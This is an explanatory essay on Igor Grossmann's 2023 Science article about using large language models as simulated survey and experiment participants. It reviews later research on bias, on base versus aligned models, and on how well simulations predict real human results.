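# Igor Grossmann on the risks of language models in social science and the case for open models

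## The 2023 article in Science and what it proposed

Igor Grossmann is a professor of psychology at the University of Waterloo in Canada, where he directs the Wisdom & Culture Lab, which studies how people make wise decisions. In June 2023 he and five coauthors published a short article in *Science* on how large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, could change research on human behavior. They expected the models to take over some of the work that human participants do in surveys and experiments. They also warned that the models carry biases and that simulated people may differ from real ones. They called for open models because outsiders cannot properly check research done on a model whose owner keeps its workings secret.

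*AI and the transformation of social science research* (2023) is a two-page Perspective, the format *Science* uses for commentary, and contains no new experiment. Grossmann wrote it with five colleagues. Matthew Feinberg works at the University of Toronto's school of management, and William Cunningham is a psychologist at the same university. Dawn Parker, Grossmann's colleague at Waterloo, belongs to its school of planning and its institute for complexity. Nicholas Christakis works on network science at Yale. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, is best known for research on forecasting. The proposals seem to follow these interests fairly closely.

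### From a survey question to a simulated answer

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, which enables it to write and answer questions. This first stage of training is called pretraining, and a model that has had no other training is a base model. Developers usually then fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change how it behaves, for example so that it follows instructions or avoids offensive answers. Aligned models, which include the chatbots most people know, are base models fine-tuned to be helpful, honest and harmless.

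Suppose a researcher wants to know how worried older rural Americans are about losing their local hospital, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). The researcher would ordinarily survey several hundred of them, but could instead prompt a language model. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), which criticizes this practice, lists the three parts of such a prompt: a description of the person, a stimulus such as a short story, and the questionnaire. Here the description might be a few lines in the first person ("I am 67, I live in rural Ohio, I am a retired teacher"), the stimulus a news item about a hospital closing, and the questionnaire the single question about worry. The researcher can give all this to an aligned model as an instruction, but would write it as an unfinished interview for a base model to continue.

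The model computes a probability for every possible next word, including each of the five numbers, rather than looking up a stored opinion. Suppose the probabilities for the numbers 1 to 5 are 5, 10, 20, 45 and 20 percent (the figures are invented). Software then draws one number at random according to those probabilities, perhaps a 4, and that is the simulated answer. A simulated participant is an LLM that a researcher prompts to answer as a described person would.

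Even this small example depends on choices the researcher makes. One is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the draw is. At temperature *T* the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At *T* = 1 nothing changes. At *T* = 0.5 the chance of a 4 rises from 45 to about 69 percent, and the chance of a 1 falls below 1 percent. The simulated public then appears to agree much more, although the researcher has changed nothing about the people in it. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four such choices: the temperature, the model, the amount of demographic detail and the way of sampling answers from the scale. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a simulation of the European Social Survey in which adding one demographic detail, a country label, raised the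 median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52.

Repeating the procedure with hundreds of different backstories produces a set of simulated participants, called a silicon sample. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle and colleagues, 2022) introduced both the term and the use of first-person backstories as prompts. Because the researcher chooses the mix of backstories, the sample can have the right proportions of old and young or Black and white respondents even if the training text did not.

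Algorithmic fidelity is how closely a model's patterns of attitudes and ideas match those of real human groups. The model's answers should match the overall average and also reproduce the real differences between groups, such as older and younger respondents. This applies to narrower groups too, such as female Republicans. Argyle and colleagues reported good fidelity for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on American survey data.

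Language models also differ in how much access researchers have to them. A closed model is proprietary, and researchers can use it only through its owner's service because the owner withholds the weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with the hardware can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it. A fully open model also comes with its training data and training code. Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Addressing Longstanding Challenges in Cognitive Science with Language Models*, observe that much behavioral research relies on closed models.

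### The case for using the models

Early in the article, Grossmann and colleagues make their most contentious proposal, that LLMs "may supplant human participants for data collection." They add that models have already produced realistic survey answers about consumer behavior. They concede that opinions differ on how feasible this is, but suggest that researchers could at least use simulated participants to generate hypotheses and then confirm them in people. A researcher with twenty possible appeals for saving the rural hospital could try them all on simulated participants, then take the best three to human respondents.

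The fallback is much easier to defend than the larger claim. If the simulation is wrong, the researcher wastes a follow-up study or misses a good idea, but doesn't publish a false finding about people based on it. *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), published a month later, took a similar position. It predicted that models would probably never fully replace participants but might help at particular stages, such as developing ideas. It also pointed out that models are poorly suited to some subjects, such as littering, gestures and the movement of crowds, because researchers have to watch people to study them. According to *Answering the persona, not the person*, proposals for silicon samples in marketing research have also mainly concerned early stages, such as pretesting and pilot studies.

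Grossmann and colleagues had several reasons to expect simulated participants to work. Pretraining draws on an enormous range of human experience and opinion, so a model's answers might vary more than those of the volunteers social scientists usually recruit. Those volunteers are often a convenience sample, people who were easy to reach, and choosing to take part makes them less typical still. Human participants also lose attention, get used to repeated questions and fall into habits of answering. Researchers can ask a model a far wider range of questions than they can ask a person.

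These reasons are not equally strong. Software plainly does not get bored, but whether the training text represents a population better than a convenience sample does is an empirical question, since people who write a great deal are not a random sample either. On this point, Grossmann and his coauthors mostly cite their own online supplement. They also say that success depends on algorithmic fidelity, on openness about how developers trained the model, and on the choice of prompts and benchmarks.

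A second group of proposals would have LLMs interact with participants in experiments. Psychologists often use a confederate, an accomplice who plays a controlled part while the real participant responds. An LLM could play that part, with one person or with a group.

An LLM could also be used inside an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which many individual agents interact and the researcher observes what the group does. Traditionally, the agents follow formal rules that the researcher sets in advance, such as "pass on a story once two of your contacts have." In the hybrid that Grossmann and colleagues propose, an LLM would supply the rules of social behavior for agents with particular characteristics and beliefs. They give the example of misinformation, where earlier research had tested a nudge that asked people to assess the quality of a news item before sharing it. Researchers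 could try the same nudge on an LLM and, if it responded as people do, place many such agents in a simulated social network to look for interventions that slow the spread of false stories. Grossmann and colleagues pose these ideas as questions, and they note that the two kinds of system are hard to combine because an LLM works from statistical patterns in language and a traditional agent from predefined rules.

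Researchers have since built simulations of this sort. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes AgentSociety, a platform used to study inflammatory messages, polarization, universal basic income and the effects of hurricanes. Researchers usually change one thing about the simulated platform and measure the overall effect over many runs. More runs give a steadier estimate for the simulated society, but they cannot correct errors in how the simulation represents people's behavior.

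The proposal that looks most like Tetlock's is to have LLMs represent opposing schools of thought. Researchers could train models on the positions in a long dispute, such as the one over how stable nuclear deterrence is, and ask them to judge the plausibility of near misses like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The models would have to pass the Ideological Turing Test, which means stating a viewpoint so well that nobody can tell their account from a real adherent's. Models that passed could generate scenarios of the future, and later ones might beat humans at combining clashing views into forecasts and policy advice. Tetlock went further in the University of Waterloo's press release for the article, *AI could replace humans in social science research*. He gave a 90 percent chance that within three years LLMs would change forecasting so much that it would make no sense for people to offer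 probabilities in serious policy debates without AI help. The three years ended in June 2026, but the prediction is hard to score because people can disagree about what makes sense.

Finally, models could be used for studies that would be unethical or impractical to run on people. Grossmann and colleagues mention the group dynamics of space travel, and research on online sexual predators, in which models could play both predator and victim and spare human participants the trauma. They also suggest testing risky interventions on simulated populations before trying them in the world. The ethical appeal is clear, but these results would be the hardest to confirm in people, because researchers would use models when they can't run the human study. A simulated Mars crew might behave plausibly but not as a real crew would, and it could be a long time before anyone found out.

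For all of these uses, Grossmann and his coauthors recommend treating a model's answers as a sample from *nonhuman* participants. Researchers should first validate whatever psychological quality they mean to measure, and should vary the prompts systematically, as they would vary the stimuli in an ordinary experiment. They would also have to choose between two kinds of model. A large model trained on diverse material should give results that generalize better to the real world (external validity), but its opacity makes it hard to say what produced a given result (internal validity). With a small model that researchers build themselves from controlled data, results should be easier to explain but generalize less well, and the model may perform less reliably.

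Grossmann and his coauthors expected LLMs to ruin online crowdworking platforms as a source of human data, which would affect even social scientists who don't want to use simulated participants. Many fields get most of their data from people on these platforms, who complete surveys and small tasks for pay. They expected this because models already matched people on simple tasks and because bots' written answers would become indistinguishable from human ones. Researchers would then need new ways to verify that their participants were human.

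The cautions take up less of the article. Training text carries the biases of the society that produced it, and developers' choices can add more. Fine-tuning a model to be fairer may make it represent people less accurately, a conflict the article calls the scientist-humanist dilemma. Proprietary models prevent researchers from examining mechanisms and repeating findings, so the article calls for open-source models and for access to models before fine-tuning. LLMs learn from "shadows" of human experience, like those on the wall of Plato's cave, and the folk psychology in books and posts may misdescribe what drives behavior. Researchers will also need ethical guidelines on privacy, fairness, environmental impact and misuse, and access to the most powerful systems will be unequal.

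### Grossmann's own essay

Grossmann also wrote about the subject alone in a 2023 essay for The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers. Academic Matters republished it. He is more guarded there about replacing people. He writes that models could substitute for participants "in the initial phase of data collection." Researchers would simulate a target group, see how a member of it reacts to a decision, and then use the results to test the most promising interventions. He also writes that LLMs "are not human stand-ins." The two remarks are compatible if researchers use the simulation only to screen ideas, which is the modest version of the *Science* proposal.

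Grossmann thinks the models at best "represent our collective wisdom" and are not intelligent individuals. He sees AI as a tool whose value depends on how people use it. He worries about hallucinations, false statements that a model presents with no sign of uncertainty, because people may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. He also worries that users may look only for material that supports what they already believe. To address both problems, he wants social scientists to teach AI literacy.

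The essay also describes a humbler role for AI, as a research assistant that works through huge volumes of online conversation. Grossmann later tested something similar. In *Shadows of wisdom*, Stavropoulos, Crone and Grossmann (2024) had LLMs classify what 347 Canadian and American adults wrote about a workplace conflict, looking for qualities such as open-mindedness and the search for compromise. The models agreed with expert human coders more than 80 percent of the time, though they did somewhat less well on intellectual humility. This use is safer than simulation because the words come from real people and experts can check a model's labels against their own. By 2026, according to *The Science of Quantitative Social Science in an Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the assistant's role had grown considerably, and tools such as Claude Code and Codex were being offered for designing studies,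 searching the literature, running the analyses and writing the reports.

Grossmann names talk of existential threat as the first obstacle to using AI in research. He thought such warnings "might be somewhat misguided, or at the very least, premature," and wanted attention on bias, misinformation and misuse instead. His reasons were that experts have a poor record of predicting social change and that present-day AI is a mathematical model that recognizes patterns, with no sentience. Neither reason is strong, because a poor forecasting record counts against confident reassurance as well as alarm, and a system can do great harm in pursuit of a badly chosen goal without being sentient. This was his view in 2023. His later work turned to AI metacognition, a system's ability to monitor and manage its own reasoning. In *Imagining and building wise machines* (2026), by Johnson, Karimi and colleagues,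 he and his coauthors still put everyday failures first but hoped that wiser machines would also help avoid catastrophic ones.

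## Bias in training data and what fine-tuning does to it

Grossmann and his coauthors have two worries about bias, which call for nearly opposite remedies. One is that models learn from text that misrepresents people. In his essay for Academic Matters, Grossmann gives the example of a model that learns mainly from English-speaking North Americans. Its results would carry that group's biases and could amplify the disparities that social scientists try to uncover. He wants fairer representation in the training data, which outsiders can check only if developers disclose that data. The other worry is that developers remove prejudices that real people hold. According to the University of Waterloo release, sociologists can't use a model to study biases that its developers have trained out of it. Better training data would not help them, because they need a model whose developers have not removed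 those biases.

### Where a bias comes from

When researchers find a bias in a model, Grossmann and colleagues want them to ask whether it correctly reflects the population or is an artifact of how developers built the model. Suppose simulated rural retirees object to foreign doctors at their local hospital. The bias is a finding if real rural retirees object just as often, but an error if the model picked up the attitude from other people's angry forum posts. According to the article, such errors can arise when a dataset lacks diversity or contains the prejudices of the people who labeled it, when a measure works better for some groups than for others, or when a model misses patterns that matter for minorities.

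Settling the question requires human data. *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, by Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, compared the stereotypes that 193 human annotators and five open models expressed about 50 identity groups. The models rated historically marginalized groups, such as transgender women, more negatively than the annotators did, and privileged groups, such as white heterosexual men, more positively. The researchers measured this distortion with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how much of one set of ratings you would have to move, and how far along the scale, to turn it into the other. The average distance between models and people was 1.5 to 2 times a baseline of about 0.32 that the researchers calculated within the human ratings. The models also simulated some groups much less faithfully than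 others, with large disparities by disability, race, nationality, language and socioeconomic status.

This looks like more bias than the models could have copied from people like the annotators. But 193 people are a small benchmark, and some may have softened their ratings out of politeness, so part of the gap could come from the human ratings. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) describes a different artifact. In its studies with 3,200 participants across 16 identities, four models misportrayed groups and flattened them, losing much of the variety within each group.

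Comparing a finished model with people doesn't show which stage of training produced a bias. If the developer has published the training data, researchers can look there for the source of a political bias. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled six datasets used to train three open models. They used other language models to label the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only a few percent of documents leaned either way, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a factor of 1.7 to 2.6 in the pretraining data and 4.5 to 6.3 in the fine-tuning data.

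They then compared the data with the models' positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare, and found an average correlation of 0.88. For Olmo 3, a model whose developers also publish its fine-tuning data, the correlation was already above 0.9 before any fine-tuning. Eight issues are not many, and a correlation can't show that the data caused the positions. Still, this slant seems to be largely in place before fine-tuning begins. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) similarly concluded that cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in reasoning, came mainly from pretraining, and that random variation in training made a small difference.

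### The scientist-humanist dilemma

In the dilemma Grossmann and colleagues describe, scientists want "pure" models that keep society's biases, so that they can simulate human behavior and trace how it has evolved. Engineers, however, have an ethical duty to protect models from those biases, because a prejudiced chatbot can do harm on a very large scale. Developers were already fine-tuning models for the world that "should be" rather than the world as it is.

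The article calls for access to base models, which would let researchers study them while the public keeps using the safer, aligned ones. This would solve the problem only if base models resemble people more closely than aligned models do, which the article assumes but does not test.

### Six models before and after alignment

Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*. Four of the six authors had also worked on *Out of One, Many*, the paper that introduced silicon samples. They compared the base and aligned versions of six open models from 2023 and 2024, drawn from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families.

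In the first study, each prompt gave the model an identity, an attitude and an unfinished sentence to complete. For example, the persona might be a Republican who dislikes Democrats and is about to give an opinion of them. The identities covered gender, race, religion, sexuality and political party, with favorite color as a harmless comparison. The attitude was like, dislike or neither. Each of the 12 models completed all 450 combinations once, producing 5,400 answers. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, coded the answers, and in a check on 450 of them it agreed with human coders about as well as those coders agreed with each other.

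The base models received only the unfinished sentence. Aligned models tend to reply to a sentence instead of finishing it, so Lyman and colleagues tried three prompts on them: the sentence alone, the sentence with a basic request to complete it, and an advanced prompt that also told the model not to editorialize or respond as an AI assistant. The figures therefore come from different prompts.

| Content of the answer | Base models (sentence alone) | Aligned models | Prompt for the aligned models |
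|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 2% | up to ten times as high | more refusals with added instructions |
| Moralizing | about 1% | about 40% | sentence alone |
| Comments as an AI assistant | under 1% | almost a quarter | advanced |
| Opinion consistent with the persona | nearly 80% | almost 20 points lower | advanced |
| Negativity about the group | about a third | about 9% | advanced |

A third of the prompts described a persona who disliked the group, so a model that stayed in character should have been negative about a third of the time. The base models were, but the aligned models were negative in only about 9 percent of their answers (about 240 of 2,700), even with the advanced prompt. Even if all 240 were among the 900 answers to prompts that specified dislike, the models would have expressed it only 27 percent of the time. A researcher using the aligned models to study hostility between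 groups would have found a much friendlier population than the one the prompts described.

Some of the missing hostility became refusals, which a researcher can see and count. A mild answer from a persona meant to be hostile is more dangerous because it looks like ordinary data. However, this study involved no human respondents. It shows how well the models followed a persona, and the researchers chose the one-third figure rather than estimating how much hostility exists.

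The differences also depended on the subject. Base and aligned models were about equally likely to give an opinion on political parties and keep it consistent with the persona. The gap on favorite colors was among the largest, which is odd if alignment only discourages opinions about vulnerable groups. Lyman and colleagues then repeated the exercise but asked each persona about cargo shorts, which people have strong views about that shouldn't depend much on their religion or race. Most of the gaps shrank, and the aligned models were slightly more likely to give an opinion and to stay in character.

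### The same models against 1,322 people

The second study compared the models with people. In an earlier survey, researchers had asked Americans for four words that describe Democrats and four that describe Republicans. Lyman and colleagues built a persona for each of 1,322 respondents from the person's ideology, party, socioeconomic status, age and gender, and had every model do both tasks as each persona. The base models again continued a text, which described the persona in the first person. The aligned models received the description in the second person and were told to answer as that person and list only four words.

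With this task, refusals almost disappeared. Most of the aligned models correctly stopped after four words, but most of the base models kept going, sometimes repeating sentences about the persona until they reached the length limit. The smaller Gemma model usually produced only one word in both versions, so Lyman and colleagues dropped it and analyzed the other ten models.

Aligned models referred to social groups less often than base models did, which brought them closer to the human respondents. In all but one pair of models, GPT-4o's success rate at guessing the writer's party from the aligned model's words was also closer to its rate for human answers. Fine-tuning made the answers more positive and less negative, but overshot the human level. It also made the words less extreme, which moved them further from the human answers. Both the human respondents and the base models used more negative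 and extreme words for Republicans than for Democrats. Alignment greatly reduced this difference, which makes the answers a less accurate measure of public opinion, though it may be desirable in a chatbot.

Lyman and colleagues conclude that neither type of model is always better. Aligned models follow instructions more reliably, while base models express a wider range of views but make more formatting mistakes. They recommend that researchers try several models on the actual task and then collect at least a small human sample for comparison. They acknowledge that neither type matched the human answers especially well, although other models and prompts might do better.

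### Newer models

Later studies have used newer models and far more human data. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of hundreds of behavioral experiments with 208,021 participants and measured the probability each model assigned to what people did. The base model did better than its fine-tuned counterpart in almost every comparison. In Qwen, a Chinese family of models, the average gap for models fine-tuned to follow instructions grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept improving. These gaps are small, since even 0.2 is conventionally considered a small effect.

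Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, offer a good explanation of why earlier studies disagreed. A researcher can add up the answers in a silicon sample (emulation) or ask the model what share of people would choose each answer (estimation). They tested three pairs of base and aligned models from Qwen3 and Olmo 3 on 59 economic questions from a 2019 Pew Research Center survey. The base models were better at emulation in every comparison. For Qwen3-14B, the average error, measured as a Wasserstein distance, was 0.46 for the base model and 0.70 for the aligned one. The aligned model therefore did worse than assuming that every answer was equally popular, which gave an error of 0.58. The aligned version of Qwen3-14B was better at estimation, with an error of 0.42 against 0.49.

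The base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70 percent of their real size, and the aligned models roughly doubled them. A researcher using base models to compare Democrats with Republicans would therefore see too little disagreement, while one using aligned models would see too much.

Fine-tuned models seem to be poorly suited to emulation because they tend to settle on one answer, while a silicon sample depends on variety. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100 returned 42 in 78 percent of calls. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), ten answers to the same question fell into about nine clusters for the base version of Qwen3-14B and fewer than four for the fine-tuned version.

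Settling on one answer does less damage where most people agree. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 base models with their fine-tuned versions on questions from 20 datasets. Fine-tuning improved scores by up to 40 points (on a scale where 100 is a perfect match) when people mostly gave the same answer, and lowered them when opinion was most divided. Larger fine-tuned models still scored higher overall than their base versions. But Hu and colleagues asked the fine-tuned models for percentages and read the base models' answers from their word probabilities, so the overall result may partly reflect the advantage in estimation that Grief-Albert and colleagues later found. Even the best models did very badly on Machiavellianism and conspiracy beliefs, often worse than if they had guessed that every answer was equally common. Social scientists study these attitudes, but developers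 train models to avoid them.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found a similar split in strategic games. In games with several rounds, where people could retaliate or build a reputation, base models predicted people's choices better than aligned models in 213 of 235 comparisons. Aligned models did better on one-shot games and simple lotteries, where people follow normative theory more closely. The result for games with several rounds is close to what Grossmann and colleagues feared from models built for the world that "should be," though the other results show that such models are sometimes the right choice.

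### What this means for the request

The evidence supports the request for base models but not the hope that they are "pure." A researcher who wants to study prejudice, or who needs a silicon sample with realistic variety, will often do better with a base model. It will still reflect the slant of its training text, and it may be harsher than real people, as in the four-word study. A researcher who wants an estimate of public opinion, or answers in a fixed format, may do better with an aligned model.

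Researchers would gain most from having both the base and fine-tuned versions of the same model, because comparing them shows which biases fine-tuning added or removed. This would partly answer the question of where a model's biases come from, though researchers would still need human data for the rest. Companies do not release base versions of the leading commercial models, so neither Lyman and colleagues nor Grief-Albert and colleagues could make this comparison for those models.

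Fine-tuning on human behavior can also make a model more like people. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, a Llama model fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments, matched human behavior better than its base model did, even on tasks it had not been trained on. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on human responses made a model's answers harder to tell from people's and closer to them in length and variety. Social scientists could therefore ask for both base models and models fine-tuned for their own purposes. The ethical half of the dilemma would remain, because a model that imitates prejudice accurately enough to be useful in research could also do harm outside it.

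## Whether simulated participants predict what people do

Grossmann and colleagues warned about "shadows" of human experience, which include folk psychology, the everyday explanations people give for behavior. A retired teacher might write that she signed a petition to save the rural hospital because she cares about health care, when she actually signed because a neighbor was standing there with a clipboard. A model trained on many such accounts would learn the stated reason. A researcher who used it to plan a campaign might then spend too much on emotional appeals and too little on having neighbors collect signatures in person.

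For this reason, Grossmann and his coauthors want researchers to validate their constructs first. A construct is a quality, such as loneliness, that researchers can't observe directly and so infer from answers to a set of questions. Psychologists trust a loneliness questionnaire partly because its scores correlate with other facts about a person, such as how often they see friends. An LLM will also produce a loneliness score, but researchers would have to show that the score correlates with the model's other answers as it does in people.

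Rossi, Harrison and Shklovski (2024), in *The Problems of LLM-generated Data in Social Science Research*, reply to the *Science* article. They point out that statisticians have long made synthetic data, but with generators designed to reproduce chosen features of a real dataset. LLM developers instead train their models to predict text. A model of society can be wrong and still useful, but only if its users know how and why it is wrong. Rossi and colleagues think this is very hard to establish for an LLM.

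The trade-off between large and small models in the *Science* article concerns external validity, whether a result also holds for other people and settings, and internal validity, whether the thing the researcher changed really caused the result. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) describes a threat to internal validity besides a large model's opacity. In an ordinary experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different messages, so the groups are otherwise alike. In a prompt, changing one detail can change others that the researcher meant to hold fixed. If only one version of the prompt mentions that the hospital is closing, the model's answers may also shift toward those of a poorer county, because closures and poverty go together in its training text. The researcher would then attribute the whole effect to the news, when part of it came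 from the implied poverty. Researchers can check external validity by comparing simulated experiments with real ones.

### Seventy experiments

Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer tested this on a large scale in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, which *Nature* published in 2026. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 119,330 participants and 469 effects. The original researchers had preregistered all 70, filing their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the analyses that worked.

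The researchers had GPT-4 simulate a representative sample of Americans in each condition of each experiment, then compared the answers across conditions. For example, if simulated respondents who read a nurse's letter rate their support for a hospital tax at 3.9 on average, and those who read nothing rate it at 3.5, the predicted treatment effect is 0.4. The real effect is the same difference among human participants. The researchers correlated the predicted effects with the real ones.

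The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human participants. An earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different archive of 476 effects. That means the predictions accounted for about 72 percent of the variation in the real effects (0.85 squared).

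GPT-4's training data might have included the published results, so the researchers looked separately at studies that nobody had published or posted by the model's training cutoff. The correlation stayed high, at 0.90 in the working paper. That is good evidence against pure memorization, although a new experiment on a familiar topic may still resemble a lot of older text. Prominent open-weight models also did well, so the result doesn't depend on one company's product.

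The predicted effects were also about twice as large as the real ones, according to Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who wrote about the study. Predictions can correlate highly with real effects and still be too large. Suppose three appeals raise support for the hospital tax by 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 points, and the model predicts 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40. The correlation is 1 because the predictions rise in proportion to the real effects, but each prediction is double the real effect.

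A researcher who only wants to pick the best appeal can ignore this error, but one who uses the prediction to set the sample size will recruit too few people, because halving an effect quadruples the sample needed to detect it. If answers have a standard deviation of 1, a conventional study needs about 400 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2, and about 1,600 per group for an effect of 0.1. A researcher who trusted a prediction of 0.2 and recruited 400 per group would have less than a 30 percent chance of detecting the real effect of 0.1. Halving all the predictions would help, but researchers know to do so only because they could compare the predictions with real experiments, and the right factor may differ for other topics or models.

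Correlations were lower on a second archive of 15 megastudies with 606 effects, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. A megastudy tests many interventions against the same outcome in one large experiment. One likely reason for the lower correlations is that rival interventions for the same goal have similar effects, which makes them hard to rank. A researcher with twenty appeals for the hospital faces a similar problem, even though that use of the model seemed the easiest to defend. The model is probably still worth consulting if the alternative is a panel of experts who would do no better. For the main archive, Bickley reports that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts beat either alone.

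### Effects that are not there

Researchers also need to know when an intervention has no effect, and simulations are bad at showing this. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews a replication of 156 psychology and management experiments with LLMs. The LLMs reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81 percent of the main effects. But depending on the model, they also gave significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that had not been significant in people. A significant simulated effect is therefore weak evidence of an effect in people.

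Newer models have the same weakness. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) compares four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 5.5, with a specialized model called Chiron on 15 studies held out for testing. The general models' predicted effect sizes correlated with the real ones at 0.54 to 0.70, against 0.87 for Chiron. They identified only 2 to 5 of the null effects, while Chiron identified 14. Chiron predicted effects less readily, so it also found fewer of the real ones (20, against 29 to 31).

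One problem is that simulated people are too alike. Researchers often report an effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. A difference of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 1 gives a *d* of 0.2. If the simulated answers have a standard deviation of only 0.4, the same difference gives a *d* of 0.5. The effect looks much bigger and is more likely to pass a significance test, even though the model's averages are correct.

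Li (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether more realistic simulated answers also give more accurate treatment effects, using three LLMs and an experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries. Realism was only weakly related to accuracy, and choosing models and prompts for their realism sometimes made the estimated effects less accurate. Two more experiments covering 20,785 people showed the same pattern.

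This can happen because a treatment effect is a difference between conditions. If a model overstates everyone's worry about the hospital by half a point in both conditions, the error cancels out. A model can also match the averages and spread of real answers quite well and still misjudge how a message changes them. Li found a wider gap between realism and accuracy for behavior than for attitudes, apparently because the models extrapolated from what people think to what they do. This closely resembles the worry about folk psychology, and it limits what the 70 experiments can show, since they were all surveys.

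### A beard, a mosquito and other rewordings

Sarah Schröder and four colleagues reject the idea of simulating participants with language models in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. They argue that a model can be expected to generalize only to text that resembles its training text. Two sentences can have nearly the same wording but very different meanings, and researchers need a simulation that responds to the meaning. The simulation also needs to work in new situations, since there is little reason to run a study whose answer is already known.

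Schröder's team tested this on moral judgments. An earlier team had found that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 short scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's. Schröder's team changed a few words, sometimes a single letter, in each of 30 of these scenarios. Four of them show how people and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, responded. A rating below zero means the rater judged the act immoral.

| Original scenario | Change | Average human rating | Average GPT-4o-mini rating |
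|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | "shame" to "shave" | −2.94 to 0.48 | −3.90 to −3.82 |
| Closing an elevator door on an elderly neighbor | "neighbor" to "mosquito" | −2.36 to 1.22 | −3.47 to −3.28 |
| Paying off debts before buying things for oneself | the things become food for one's children | 2.56 to −0.32 | 3.70 to 3.81 |
| Breaking a wounded combatant's hand to get information | "broke" to "took" | −2.30 to −1.16 | −3.94 to −2.59 |

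In the first three cases, people's ratings changed but the model's barely did. It even rated paying debts before feeding one's children slightly higher than the original. In the fourth case, the model's rating changed a little more than the human one, so it did respond to some small changes. The team also reports notable discrepancies for Centaur, the model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, and large disagreements between models on the new scenarios.

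The experiment shows that a model can reach a correlation of 0.95 on familiar items and still make serious errors on unfamiliar ones. Simulation does not always fail on new material, however, since GPT-4's predictions held up on experiments that could not have been in its training data. The difference may be that those experiments, though new, used ordinary messages about ordinary subjects, while an elevator door closing on an elderly mosquito is very unlike anything in the training text. Larger models may well predict responses to the mosquito scenario accurately. But a researcher with a novel question still can't tell in advance whether simulation will work, so Schröder's team wants validation against human responses for every new application.

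### One researcher's choices and one person's twin

A simulation is harder to validate when researchers can set it up in many different ways. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Jamie Cummins simulated 85 real people who had completed two questionnaires, one on racial preferences and one on the belief that people get what they deserve. Cummins used 252 combinations of models, temperatures and other settings, and each combination produced its own version of the 85 people.

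Cummins then checked whether the simulated answers ranked the participants correctly, matched the distribution of real answers and reproduced the correlation between the two questionnaires. Quality varied widely, and combinations of settings that did well on one measure often did badly on another, so a researcher cannot find the best settings once and use them for everything. With 252 defensible choices, a researcher could also try several and report the one that supports a favored theory, perhaps without noticing. The test was small, with 85 people and two questionnaires, but adding more choices would make the problem worse.

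One way to try to improve predictions is to give the model much more information about each person. A digital twin is a simulated participant built from one real person's earlier answers or interviews. Hullman and colleagues describe a study in which twins based on long interviews with about 1,000 people were 85 percent as accurate at reproducing survey answers as the people themselves were two weeks later. This is a sensible standard because people don't repeat their own answers perfectly. For example, if a woman gives the same answer 80 percent of the time and her twin matches her 68 percent of the time, the twin scores 85 percent.

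Zhang and Ma's results were less encouraging. Across 17 tasks, their twins' accuracy averaged 68 to 72 percent, depending on the model. But for single questions, the correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's was mostly below 0.30, and for about half the tasks it was no better than chance. A twin can be accurate without using any information about the individual. If 70 percent of people choose the same option, a twin that always chooses it will be right 70 percent of the time. Richer information helped when it was relevant. In a later study of personality, twins built from closely related answers did almost as well as twins built from everything available, and much better than twins built from demographics alone.

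The twins reproduced only 5 to 11 of 16 well-known effects from research on decision-making. In one classic task, people see an arbitrary number before they estimate how many countries there are in Africa, and their estimates shift toward that number. One model gave the correct answer, 54, in 99.95 percent of cases, so the arbitrary number could have almost no effect. In a vaccine scenario, about 45 percent of people typically refuse because harm from acting feels worse than harm from doing nothing. In the five models with reported figures, 0.2 to 9.4 percent of the twins refused.

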